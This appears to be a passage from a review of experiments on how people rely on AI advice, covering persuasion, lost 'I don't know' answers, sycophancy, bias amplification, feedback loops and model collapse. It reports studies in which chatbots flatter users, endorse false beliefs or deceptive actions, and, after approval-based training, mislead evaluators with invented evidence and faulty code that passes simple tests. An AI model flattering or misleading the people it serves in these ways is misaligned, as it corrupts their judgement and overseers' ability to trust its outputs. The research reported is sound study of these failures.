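The third experiment by Jones and colleagues offers some evidence that giving reasons for advice helps. Among students without feedback, when the advice correctly contradicted their answers, 25% changed them after the one-line message and 81% after a conversation. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 32% and 48%. Conversation therefore made wrong advice more persuasive, but it increased the persuasiveness of right advice much more.

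The researchers had not planned this comparison. It also uses the first four questions, where the assistant was either always right or always wrong, so trust from earlier conversations could explain part of the gap. In the first two experiments, the gap appeared on the first question (84% for right answers and 57% for wrong ones), before any trust could build up. In the third, it was small on the first question and grew later.

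Arguments for the right answer lost their advantage over arguments for the wrong one when students were unsure of their answer. On the last question of the first experiment, the assistant persuaded 76% of students when it argued for the right answer and 82% when it argued for the wrong one. Without some knowledge of physics, a student has little to test a bad argument against. People most often consult chatbots about things they don't already know, so they are probably in this position more often than not.

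In the fourth experiment, 263 people recruited online discussed questions with either another participant or GPT-5, a later OpenAI model. The researchers again chose which answer the adviser would defend, and everyone received feedback. People ended up with the adviser's answer in 83% of conversations with the AI and 65% of those with a human. These figures include conversations in which the two sides agreed from the start. When they disagreed on the first question, the figures were 83% for the AI and 50% for the human adviser.

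A preference for machines is unlikely to explain the gap, because the instructions called both kinds of adviser "an advisor", and people who had a human adviser guessed no better than chance whether it was human. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers'. The human advisers were strangers with no special knowledge of the questions, and they often had to defend an answer they had rejected. The experiment therefore shows only that GPT-5 argues better than an amateur who has been assigned a position. Jones and colleagues also cite research in which language models influenced political opinions as effectively as expert debaters.

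Human advisers had more trouble than GPT-5 defending wrong answers. On the last question, they succeeded 65% of the time when they argued for the right answer and 33% when they argued for the wrong one, compared with 78% and 63% for GPT-5. They did worst, at 26%, when they argued for a wrong answer they had not chosen themselves. Perhaps people argue badly for things they don't believe, which gives the listener a useful clue. But the difference between GPT-5 and the human advisers in this respect could be due to chance.

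### Giving up "I don't know"

All of these experiments required participants to answer. Outside the laboratory, people can decline, which is often the best choice for someone who doesn't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to decline. In five experiments with 3,132 participants in total, they asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. All participants could decline to answer, and only some had access to AI advice.

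The researchers designed the questions so that the AI would get them wrong. The questions were about small visual details, which rarely appear in the online text that language models learn from, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always failed on them. More capable models, including GPT-5.5, often answered all but the hardest question correctly. The design measures how people behave when the advice is bad, so the AI's failure rate is not an estimate of how often chatbots are wrong.

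In the second experiment, "I don't know" and similar responses made up 44% of answers without AI and 3% with it. In the other four experiments, they made up 17% to 36% of answers without AI and 1% to 6% with it. Across the groups that had no money at stake, accuracy was 27.5% without AI and 9.2% with it. Average confidence, which only the third experiment measured, was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

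Part of the rise in confidence may be automatic, because people who say they don't know probably report little confidence, and almost nobody with AI access said they didn't know. But this can explain only a little of the rise. In the third experiment, people without AI said they didn't know in 17% of their answers. Even if they had reported zero confidence in all of those, their average confidence in the remaining answers would have been about 36.

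The fall in accuracy is more surprising, because it means the advice did more than replace "I don't know" with wrong answers. In the fourth experiment, with 843 participants, the number of right answers also fell. The experiment also examined how participants responded when they gained ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining.

| | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
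|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI, no money at stake | 28% | 32% | 40% |
| With AI, no money at stake | 11% | 2% | 87% |
| Without AI, money at stake | 27% | 41% | 32% |
| With AI, money at stake | 16% | 8% | 76% |

People gave far fewer right answers when AI was available. Some must have abandoned an answer they knew or could have worked out, as in the hotel-review experiment.

With money at stake, participants consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%, although the advice was no better. Some of them evidently had knowledge or doubts that they had not used when nothing was at stake. But at the rates in the table, someone with AI access would still lose about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for someone without it. Someone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

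Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI access would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline to answer, but found no sign of this in any of the three experiments that used incentives. The drop in "I don't know" answers also did not depend on people choosing to ask for advice. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in many search engines, and these answers still fell from 35% to 1% without money at stake and from 39% to 7% with it.

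The researchers argue that this behaviour cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was nearly always wrong. But the participants did not know that, and the experiments never tested whether people stop answering "I don't know" as readily when the advice is usually right and doing so would mostly be an improvement.

Marcoccia and colleagues describe similar results from experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026), who secretly varied the accuracy of an AI assistant. People who consulted the assistant when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, even after it had made errors. Shaw and Nave called this "cognitive surrender", and neither incentives nor time pressure eliminated it. They did not measure whether people declined to answer.

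Professional training does not seem to remove the problem. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) describes a 2025 randomised trial in which physicians used a leading language model for diagnosis and showed significant automation bias when the model was wrong. "Significant" here means unlikely to be due to chance, and the effect could still be small.

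People can answer questions much more accurately with help from a chatbot that is mostly right. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, analysed data from ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The workers answered alone and then again with help from either GPT-4o or a weaker language model, Llama-3.1-8b. Their accuracy rose from 61% to 82%.

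Workers who had GPT-4o could have gained more from it. When they disagreed with it, they adopted its answer about 70% of the time. Kong and colleagues calculated that a rule based on the worker's confidence and the model's accuracy on each question would have adopted it about 92% of the time and raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%. The same kind of rule did slightly worse than the workers who had Llama. Those workers could read the model's reasoning, which the rule could not use, so this is further evidence that people can sometimes use reasons to spot a bad answer.

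The missing "I don't know" answers also matter for AI systems that learn from people. If someone labelling data declines to label a difficult example, the engineers know they have a gap, which a wrong label from a chatbot would have hidden.

### When the assistant repeats the user's mistake

In the experiments described so far, the wrong answer came from the chatbot, but it can also come from the user. Some training methods encourage *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. A sycophantic chatbot can repeat a user's mistake back to them as advice.

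In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) looked for this in open-ended conversations. Sixty adults with little experience of chatbots each completed four survival exercises, in which they ranked items by importance in a hypothetical emergency. They first ranked the items alone, then discussed their ranking with GPT-4o and submitted a final one. The researchers scored the rankings by how closely they matched those of experts, giving most weight to the top places.

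People who began with worse rankings received worse advice. When a person's first ranking scored 0.2 lower on a scale from 0 to 1, the advice scored about 0.1 lower. GPT-4o also recommended more wrong items to people who had listed more wrong items. When the advice contained a larger share of a person's wrong items, the advice was worse, almost by definition, and the person's final ranking was also worse.

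These results are consistent with GPT-4o copying the users' errors, but they don't prove it. Some items may look useful to both people and language models, in which case both would choose them independently. Researchers could separate the two explanations by randomly giving the model good or bad first rankings and comparing its advice with the ranking it produces without being shown one. If copying is the main cause, users with the worst first rankings are the least likely to have their errors corrected.

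Koyuturk and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem. After the first two exercises, everyone watched a short video about AI that included a warning about sycophancy. About half the participants then learned how to counter it by leaving their own assumptions out of their prompts, asking for criticism and requesting evidence. The others received general advice on writing clear prompts.

In the group that received the specific training, GPT-4o was less likely than in the other group to place a user's wrong items at exactly the same positions in the ranking. But it did not repeat fewer wrong items overall, and the final rankings were no better. Both groups had heard the warning, so the experiment tested only the effect of the extra training, and with sixty people it could have missed a modest benefit.

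Users may also like the behaviour that misleads them. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (Hopkins, Modi and colleagues, 2026) discusses experiments by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2026. Across 11 language models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the actions involved deception or broke the law. This figure is relative, so if people approved of 40 actions out of 100, the models would approve of about 60.

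Sycophantic replies made people less willing to take responsibility and to repair a conflict with someone else. People preferred these replies, which also increased their trust in the system and their dependence on it. Personal conflicts have no agreed correct answer, so the 49% is not an error rate. Some of the extra approval may have been deserved, though that is less plausible when the user had deceived someone.

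These preferences make users less likely to abandon systems that give bad advice. Hopkins and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which sycophancy distorts people's judgement and keeps them coming back. Consistent with this, flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with successful persuasion in the conversations that Jones and colleagues collected. In their experiments, feedback reduced trust in an assistant that was always wrong, but someone who asks a chatbot whether they were right to stop speaking to their brother will rarely get such clear feedback.

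### Why agreement is weak evidence

People often treat a second opinion as a check on the first, which works if the second had a fair chance of being different. In a hypothetical example, a user is 60% sure of the answer to a two-option question and consults an assistant that is right 80% of the time. If the assistant independently reaches the same answer, the user can be about 86% sure.

Now suppose the assistant repeats the user's answer half the time and gives its own the other half. It would agree with the user in 90% of cases where the user is right and 60% of cases where the user is wrong. Because it agrees so often in either case, its agreement should raise the user's confidence only from 60% to about 69%. If it always repeated the user's answer, its agreement should leave the user's confidence at 60%.

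Disagreement is still informative, because an assistant that tends to agree can contradict the user only when it has reached its own answer. In each of the first two versions of the example, disagreement should lower the user's confidence from 60% to about 27%. A user who knows that a chatbot is sycophantic should therefore largely ignore its praise but take its objections as seriously as before.

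Agreement between a person and a chatbot can be weak evidence even when the chatbot isn't flattering the person. A student and a chatbot may both have learned a mistake from the same popular textbook. A student who then treats the chatbot's answer as new support counts the textbook twice. Researchers call this *correlation neglect*. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines it as treating one's own evidence and the AI's as independent, given the true answer, when they are not. In the later model by Kong and colleagues, a person who does this can become less accurate with a weak assistant than without one, if the person and the assistant share much of their evidence.

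*A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who takes an AI's agreement as confirmation of a wrong diagnosis. In Infobae's *El MIT creó un modelo que predice cuándo la IA mejora* (2026), Amine Bennouna, one of the researchers, compares the effect to an echo chamber.

Kong and colleagues' own data do not show that this happens much. They estimated that the ChatBench workers already had only about 7% of the evidence behind GPT-4o's answers and 13% of the evidence behind Llama's. The overlap was largest in mathematics, at about 20%, and close to zero in moral reasoning. The data were inconsistent with workers ignoring the overlap completely, but could not show how well workers allowed for it. The clearer problem was that workers gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved.

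These estimates probably miss sycophancy, however, because Kong and colleagues measured each model's evidence by how often it answered a question correctly over repeated attempts. That method does not capture a model changing its answer to suit the user in conversation. A chatbot could have little evidence in common with a user at the start and still end up repeating the user's view. These experiments do not establish whether people allow for that when they judge its agreement.

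There is some reason to doubt that they do. Jones and colleagues cite work by Pescetelli and Yeung, who found that people without feedback come to trust advisers who confidently agree with them. This is reasonable when advisers judge independently and people are usually right, because an adviser who agrees with them is then probably accurate. With a sycophantic chatbot, people would come to trust it even though its agreement is no evidence of accuracy. Jones and colleagues prevented this by making the assistant agree with exactly half of each student's answers in the first four conversations, so their results cannot show how trust develops in an assistant that nearly always agrees.

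The simplest precaution is to ask the chatbot a question before revealing one's own answer. The chatbot then cannot copy that answer, although both may still repeat errors they learned from the same source. Similarly, an organisation that checks its training data by accepting labels on which a person and a chatbot agree should make sure that neither saw the other's answer first.

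## Experiments on AI systems trained on human judgements or machine output

A model trained on flawed labels can turn out much worse than the labels, and sometimes better. Researchers can study this without human participants, because they control the training data and can compare it with the model's outputs.

### How a model can exceed the bias in its data

Suppose that people sort examples into A and B, that 53% of their labels are A, and that nothing in the examples helps to predict the label. A *classifier* (a model that assigns examples to categories) that always gives the more likely label answers A every time. It matches the labels in 53% of cases, and no other rule can do better. A classifier that answers at random, in the same proportions as the labels, says A only 53% of the time but matches the labels in 50.2% of cases (0.53² + 0.47²). The first classifier is slightly more accurate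 but far more biased toward A. Developers usually want accuracy, so most classifiers work like the first one.

The effect shrinks when the examples carry useful information. Suppose each example has a numerical score, the scores in each group are normally distributed, and the A examples score higher on average than the B examples. The most accurate classifier labels 55% of examples as A if the two averages are one standard deviation apart, 73% if they are a fifth of a standard deviation apart, and 89% if they are a tenth of a standard deviation apart.

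*Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (2024) proves a general version of this for classifiers whose estimated probabilities are accurate. Choosing the most likely label amplifies bias most when the inputs are uninformative and not at all when the classifier is perfect. Between these extremes, the amplification cannot exceed the classifier's average error. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) had already shown that when two categories overlap heavily, even the best possible classifier may almost always give the same label, although the two labels are almost equally common.

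Careless labelling can also turn a small bias into a large one. Suppose half of a travel website's reviews are fake. One team of readers catches every fake but labels 6% of the genuine reviews as fake. A second team misses 40% of the fakes and labels 46% of the genuine reviews as fake. Both teams label 53% of all the reviews as fake. With enough data, a model trained on the first team's labels will call a review fake when the chance that it is fake, given the evidence, is above 47%. For a model trained on the second team's labels, the threshold is 29%, so it will call many reviews fake that are probably genuine.

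That second model could also be much more accurate than its labellers. If every review were easy to classify, the model would get all of them right even though the second team would mislabel 43% of them, because the team still labels each kind of review correctly more often than not. Random labelling mistakes cancel out when the reviews follow a clear pattern. A small bias in the labels matters most when the pattern is unclear.

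Experiments have produced mixed results. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022), Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues found that the strength of amplification varied with a model's accuracy, size and overconfidence, and with the amount of training data. Amplification appeared mainly when a person's group was easier to recognise than the category the model had to predict. If a photograph clearly shows that someone is a woman but not whether she is a doctor or a nurse, the model is likely to use her sex to guess. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) reports that a larger difference in label noise between two groups reduced amplification on a set of coloured digits. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot found that a model trained on people's slightly biased judgements of faces amplified the bias.

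### Retraining on a model's own labels

Bias could grow further each time engineers retrain a model on examples that it has labelled. Taori and Hashimoto (2022) simulated this process in *Data Feedback Loops*. They trained the first model only on human-labelled data. In each later round, they added new examples, some labelled by humans and some by the current model, and trained a new model on all the data collected so far. The model labelled either 50% or 80% of the new examples.

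They showed that bias stays within limits if the training method is *consistently calibrated*, which means that the bias of a model's outputs differs from the bias of its training data by no more than some amount δ. (This is a property of the training method and has nothing to do with calibrated trust.) If people supply *m* new labels in each round and the model supplies *k*, the total amplification cannot exceed

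(*m* + *k*) / *m* × δ,

however many rounds there are.

A simple case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose the human labels are unbiased and the model's bias has settled at some level *b*. The model's labels make up *k*/(*m* + *k*) of the data, so the data's average bias is *k*/(*m* + *k*) × *b*. The next model adds at most δ to this bias. If it adds the full δ and the bias stays at *b*, then *b* = *k*/(*m* + *k*) × *b* + δ, which gives the formula. The limit is twice δ when the model supplies half of the new labels and five times δ when it supplies 80%. The proof assumes that δ does not grow as the dataset grows.

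In the first experiment, half of the images showed dogs and the rest showed nine other kinds of object. After 90 rounds, the share of images that the model labelled as dogs rose by 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. Accuracy also rose, by 1.6 and 2.4 points respectively, because the dataset had grown tenfold, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the shift towards dogs.

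The second experiment used photographs of activities, and the model had to label who was taking part. Taori and Hashimoto looked at activities for which 60% to 80% of the labels in the original data were female, with an overall share of about 70%. The first model answered "female" for 90% of these images. After 16 rounds, the share was 97% when the model supplied 80% of the new labels and 95% when it supplied half. Activities with mostly male labels became more male in the same way. The formula set no useful limit here, because with δ at 20 points it allowed a rise of 40 or 100 points, which would take the share above 100%. Most of the increase came before any feedback. Ordinary training on human labels added 20 points, and the loop added only another five to seven.

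In the third experiment, the small language model GPT-2 completed sentences, and the results depended heavily on the method of choosing words. Nucleus sampling draws each word at random from the more probable candidates. Beam search looks for the most probable sentence, so it resembles a classifier that always gives the more likely label. The researchers counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. After 13 rounds, the average number per completion had risen from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search, which was more than the formula predicted. The share of toxic completions stayed at 14.5% with sampling and fell to 11.5% with beam search. This fall was also a distortion, because 23% of the original data was toxic.

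Taori and Hashimoto then tried to stabilise beam search by training the model for five times as long, until it fitted its training data far too closely. Earlier research had suggested that classifiers trained in this way reproduce the proportions in their data, as a sampler would. The final number of quotation marks fell from 5.7 to 0.8. However, the model's perplexity on unfamiliar text, a measure of how badly it predicts, rose from 32 to 599, and the share of its five-word sequences that came straight from the training data rose from 11% to 25%. The result is therefore more useful as support for the theory than as a practical remedy.

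In all three experiments, the new human labels came from the same source as the original ones, so people never adopted the model's errors. Where moderators see a model's label before they decide, bias could grow faster than these results suggest. It could also grow more slowly, because every model label went into the data unchecked, and real moderators would correct some of them.

### Training on human approval

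Chatbots learn from a different kind of human judgement, people's approval of their answers, in a process called *preference training*. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual steps of the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters first judge a set of answers, often by choosing the better of two. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict their judgements. Developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers receive higher predicted approval. This training favours correct answers only to the extent that raters recognise and reward correctness.

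Wen and colleagues point out that raters short of time overlook subtle errors and approve flawed answers that are assertive, long or flattering. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, add that raters may favour an answer because it seems supportive of the user, or because they share the user's misconception. They conjecture that shared misconceptions are a worse problem when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, but they have not tested this. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes an audit for biases that come from shifts in the raters' state.

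Optimisation can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. Under the standard theory that Shapira and colleagues use, training multiplies the probability of each answer by *e*^(β*r*), where *r* is the answer's reward and β is how hard the developers optimise. Suppose a user states a false belief that the model, before this training, would endorse 20% of the time and correct 80% of the time, and that raters prefer the endorsement in 55% of comparisons. In the simplest case, where all endorsements earn one reward and all corrections another, training multiplies the odds of an endorsement by (55/45)^β. The model then endorses the false belief 23% of the time when β is 1, 41% when it is 5 and 65% when it is 10.

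If raters preferred the correction in 55% of comparisons, the same process would make endorsements rarer. If the model almost never endorses the belief to begin with, mild optimisation has few endorsements to reinforce. The theory therefore implies that optimisation strengthens whichever tendency the reward already favours, not that optimising for approval always produces sycophancy.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour sycophantic answers, using questions to which a user had added a mistaken view. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The answers that agreed scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the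 theory predicts, choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less common on the others. Because they used existing reward models, they could not determine whether raters' preferences or flaws in the reward models caused the higher scores for agreement.

### Approval without correctness

Wen and colleagues tested whether training a language model on approval makes its wrong answers harder for people to detect. In one task, a small model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers and ten programming students, who judged outputs from before and after the training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

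| | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three versions. Rates of over-reliance, shown in the last two columns, rose by 18 to 24 points. With the first reward model, evaluators were wrong about 58.5% of all answers after the training, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

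Evaluators put in at least as much effort after the training as before. They used their full three minutes on the questions both times and spent slightly longer on the later programs. But the arguments for wrong answers had become more consistent, and their invented evidence more convincing. Faulty programs had become harder to read, yet they more often passed the few simple tests that evaluators wrote for them.

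For comparison, the researchers trained models on true correctness instead. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the imperfect reward caused the problem, rather than the training method alone.

The programming result reflects human approval only indirectly. There were too few human ratings to train a reward model, so the researchers instead rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, after observing that people relied on similar checks. Both models were small and are now old. Evaluators with more time might also have caught more errors, although few people who rate chatbot answers spend even three minutes on one.

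In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model sycophantic. The checks before release had not stopped the update from reaching the public. Shapira and colleagues cite an account in which OpenAI attributes a change of this kind to giving too much weight to short-term preference signals in training. This fits the theory, but one company's explanation of one failure is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes only the reward, because an update to a commercial model can change several things at once.

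### Where sycophancy comes from

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) complicates the idea that models learn to flatter simply because raters like flattery. The Meta researchers used a language model to grade answers in three public collections of human preferences. It graded how far each answer agreed with the user and whether agreement was appropriate. The grader matched human judgements in about 92% of test cases.

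In most comparisons, the answers were equally agreeable or nearly so. Where they differed, raters chose the more agreeable one in about 59% of cases in both Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection and Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares models, and in about 52% of cases in Community Alignment, a collection from five countries. Much of this preference was for agreement with valid claims, which a good answer should agree with. When the claims were invalid moral or interpersonal ones, the more agreeable answer's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, but was slightly below its loss rate in Community Alignment. Preferences therefore depend heavily on who the raters are and what researchers ask them to do.

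Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple explanation that raters reward flattery. A large effect is still possible, since the example above began with a preference of only 55 to 45. The researchers did not train a model on the three collections, so their data cannot show how much a weak preference would grow in training.

Researchers ran a training experiment in which an AI judge replaced human raters, an arrangement many developers now use. They asked a language model to write grading instructions for 20 desirable qualities, such as supportiveness. Some instructions equated the quality with agreement. Those for social harmony, for example, rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained with such instructions agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% when trained with instructions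 that favoured the opposite qualities. The gap grew from 0.3 percentage points after ten training steps to about three after 1,000. The researchers had picked the 20 qualities because they seemed likely to produce this effect, and qualities chosen at random moved the result in both directions.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) looked for the stage of training at which sycophancy appears. They tested 13 versions of models from five families, including *base models*, which have been trained only to continue text, not to act as assistants. They distinguished a model's response to a suggestion in the question from its response to an objection after it has answered.

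Every base model already shifted towards an answer suggested in the question, and it shifted more when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. No rater taught the models to do this, so they presumably learned it from human writing, in which professors are more often right. Later training left the sources' order of influence largely unchanged, but it also made the models much more confident in their first answers, so they changed them less often. Counting only changed answers could therefore make this confidence look like resistance to flattery.

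The results were different when the researchers objected to correct answers without giving a reason, replying "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". Base models mostly kept their answers. The released models, which had been trained as assistants, abandoned more than half of the answers they had held least firmly and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly. When the objection named a wrong alternative, they switched to it in 61% to 100% of cases.

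Preference training is only one cause of a model's tendency to give in. Before preference training, developers usually train a model to imitate examples of good answers. In the Tülu-3 family of models, the tendency was strongest after this imitation stage, and preference training reduced it. In the OLMo-2 family, it grew at every stage. The experiment covered mainly small models that answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, so larger models that reason before they answer could behave differently.

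Information about the user can also increase sycophancy after training has ended. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of a fictional user before a message designed to invite agreement. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models tested, by an average of seven percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The messages were deliberately difficult, so these figures are weak evidence of how often the models flatter people in everyday use.

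### Model collapse

Other experiments leave people out and train models on text or images generated by earlier models. This can cause *model collapse*, a loss of variety and accuracy that Shumailov and colleagues made widely known in 2024. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they found that each model produces rare material slightly less often than it appears in the training data, so each generation loses more of it until only common and repetitive material remains.

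Suppose 1% of hotel reviews mention wheelchair access, and a model that has learned this rate writes 100 new reviews. There is a 37% chance that none of them will mention it. If none do, a model trained only on those 100 reviews cannot learn about the topic from them. A topic that appears in half of the original reviews will almost certainly appear in the new ones.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied, also in 2024, that collapse depends on discarding the human data. If developers keep it and add synthetic data, they argued, the errors stay within limits. To see why this could work, suppose each model only has to learn the average hotel rating. The first learns it from 100 real ratings, with some random error, and generates 100 new ratings around its estimate. If the second model learns only from these, it inherits the first model's error and adds its own. The expected squared error grows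 by the same amount with each further model trained this way.

If every model instead learns from all the ratings so far, the newest batch makes up half the data for the second model, a third for the third, and so on, so each new random error counts for less. The total grows in proportion to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds 1.65.

| Expected squared error (first model = 1) | 10th model | 100th model |
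|---|---|---|
| Only the latest synthetic batch | 10 | 100 |
| All batches kept, with the first one real | 1.55 | 1.63 |
| The same amount of data, all real | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Whether the middle row shows a collapse depends on the definition. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports that Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in the literature in 2025. Under one, any increase in error over training on the real data alone counts as collapse, so the middle row qualifies. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) compares models with ones trained on the same *amount* of natural data. By that standard the tenth model has collapsed badly, since its error is over 15 times as large. But the same paper summarises the concern about collapse as models getting steadily worse until they are useless, and the middle row does not show that.

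The dispute is therefore partly about words and partly about facts. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) treats collapse as inevitable when models train on synthetic data alone, and few researchers seem to contest this. It accepts that keeping real data can reduce the problem, but it also cites research in which even a small share of synthetic data caused collapse, and a proof that stability requires a high enough share of real data. The share of real data falls when developers keep adding synthetic text to a fixed human collection. *ForTIFAI* (2025) used a set-up inspired by Gerstgrasser and colleagues in which the real share fell from 100% to 15% over six stages, and measured how many stages passed before performance dropped below a threshold. The paper evidently does not treat keeping the real data as a complete solution.

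An average is also a poor measure of performance on rare material. *Position* (2026) argues that languages and dialects with little written text are especially vulnerable to collapse, because synthetic text can easily exceed what their speakers have written, and new human text is expensive to collect. A model could keep its overall quality in English while losing much of its ability in a small language. This argument is based on how collapse works and still needs to be tested with measurements across many languages.

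Keeping old human data also gives weaker protection against errors that are always in the same direction. Suppose every model in the ratings example overestimates the average of its training data by 0.1 points. If all batches are kept and people supply no new ratings, the tenth model is about 0.29 points too high and the hundredth about 0.52, and the bias keeps rising slowly without limit. Taori and Hashimoto's theory gives the same result when people supply no new labels. If people supply half of the new ratings in every round, the bias never exceeds 0.2 points.

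Those new ratings help only if people make them independently. If the travel website's moderators mostly confirm the verdict on the screen, their ratings are not independent.

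## Experiments that follow an error from people to AI and back

People who judge a case before seeing a model's verdict may still have picked up the model's bias from earlier cases. Researchers can test this by passing an error from people to a model and then to other people. Glickman and Sharot (2024) did this in a series of experiments with 1,401 participants in total, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*.

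### One pass round the cycle

In the main experiment, 50 people each saw 100 sets of 12 faces, for half a second per set, and judged whether the faces were more sad or more happy on average. The researchers made the faces by blending sad and happy expressions of the same person, so they could calculate the right answer. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time (95% confidence interval: 51% to 56%). This small bias shrank with practice, from 57% in the first block of trials to 52% in the rest.

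The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new sets, half of which were more sad. The network classified 65% as more sad. It was slightly more accurate than the participants (66% compared with 63%), but about five times as biased.

To find out why, Glickman and Sharot trained the same network on three other kinds of label. In the table, bias is the share of "more sad" answers minus 50%, in percentage points.

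| Training labels | Accuracy of the labels | Bias of the labels | Accuracy of the network | Bias of the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 0 | 96% | 1 |
| Correct, except for 3% switched to "more sad" | 97% | 3 | 94% | 3 |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 | 66% | 15 |
| Random, with a slight lean to "more sad" | 50% | 3 | 50% | 50 |

The labels in the last three rows are equally biased, but the network's bias ranges from 3 to 50 points. When trained on random labels, it classified every set as more sad, as the theory of bias amplification predicts. The noise in people's answers therefore contributed more to the network's bias than their slight tendency to answer "more sad".

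In the last step, 50 new people judged 150 sets alone and then another 300 with the network, in a judge-advisor design. For each of the 300 sets, they gave a first answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own, which they did in 33% of disagreements. The main measure was the first answer. The share of "more sad" first answers was 49.9% at baseline, averaged 56.3% while they worked with the network and reached 61.4% in the last of six blocks. These participants had also begun with a slight bias, but lost it during the baseline trials. Working with the network brought the bias back and made it larger than the original participants' had been.

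A deployed system would normally store people's final answers, which would have been more biased still. If participants gave in equally often in both directions, changing their answers in a third of disagreements would have closed a third of the remaining gap between 56% and the network's 65%, making the final answers about 59% "more sad".

### Human answers and swapped labels

Glickman and Sharot repeated the sequence with people in place of the network. A second group studied 100 sets with the first group's answers, then judged ten new sets alone and answered "more sad" 55% of the time. The rise from 53% could easily be due to chance, but some growth remains possible because the confidence interval for the difference runs from −2 to +6 percentage points. A third group then worked with the second group's answers, and their own "more sad" answers rose from 50.6% at baseline to 51.5%, which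 could also be due to chance.

This comparison alone cannot show that people learn more readily from AI, because the human answers were less biased than the network's, so participants had less bias to learn. The researchers ran two more versions in which they misled participants about where the answers came from.

| Answers shown | What participants were told | "More sad" in the answers shown | Changed their answer when contradicted | Rise in their own "more sad" first answers |
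|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's | AI | 65% | 33% | 6.4 points |
| Network's | Another participant | 65% | 17% | 3.9 points |
| People's | AI | 55% | 32% | 2.5 points |
| People's | Another participant | 55% | 11% | 0.9 points |

People gave in two to three times as often when they believed the answers came from AI. Whether the answers were labelled as AI or human had less effect on the bias in people's first answers. The network's answers raised that bias more than people's answers did under either label, and the label's effect showed only as a difference in bias that grew over the six blocks.

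In all four versions, participants became no more biased than the answers they saw. Those who worked with the network came close by the last block, at 61% compared with 65% for the network's answers. Those who saw human answers described as AI reached 54.6%, almost exactly the rate in those answers. The bias therefore grew when the network learned from people, and the next group of people adopted most of it but did not add to it.

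The experiment covers only one pass through the cycle, although the paper's abstract describes a "snowball effect". For the bias to keep growing, a second network trained on the influenced participants' answers would have to be more biased than the first, and the researchers did not train one. Its training labels would lean further towards "more sad", which should make it more biased. But if the first network's advice had also made people's answers more consistent, the labels would contain less noise, which the control experiments suggest would reduce amplification. Researchers can use mathematical models to explore which effect would be stronger over many rounds, given assumptions about how people and networks learn.

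### Accurate, biased and noisy algorithms

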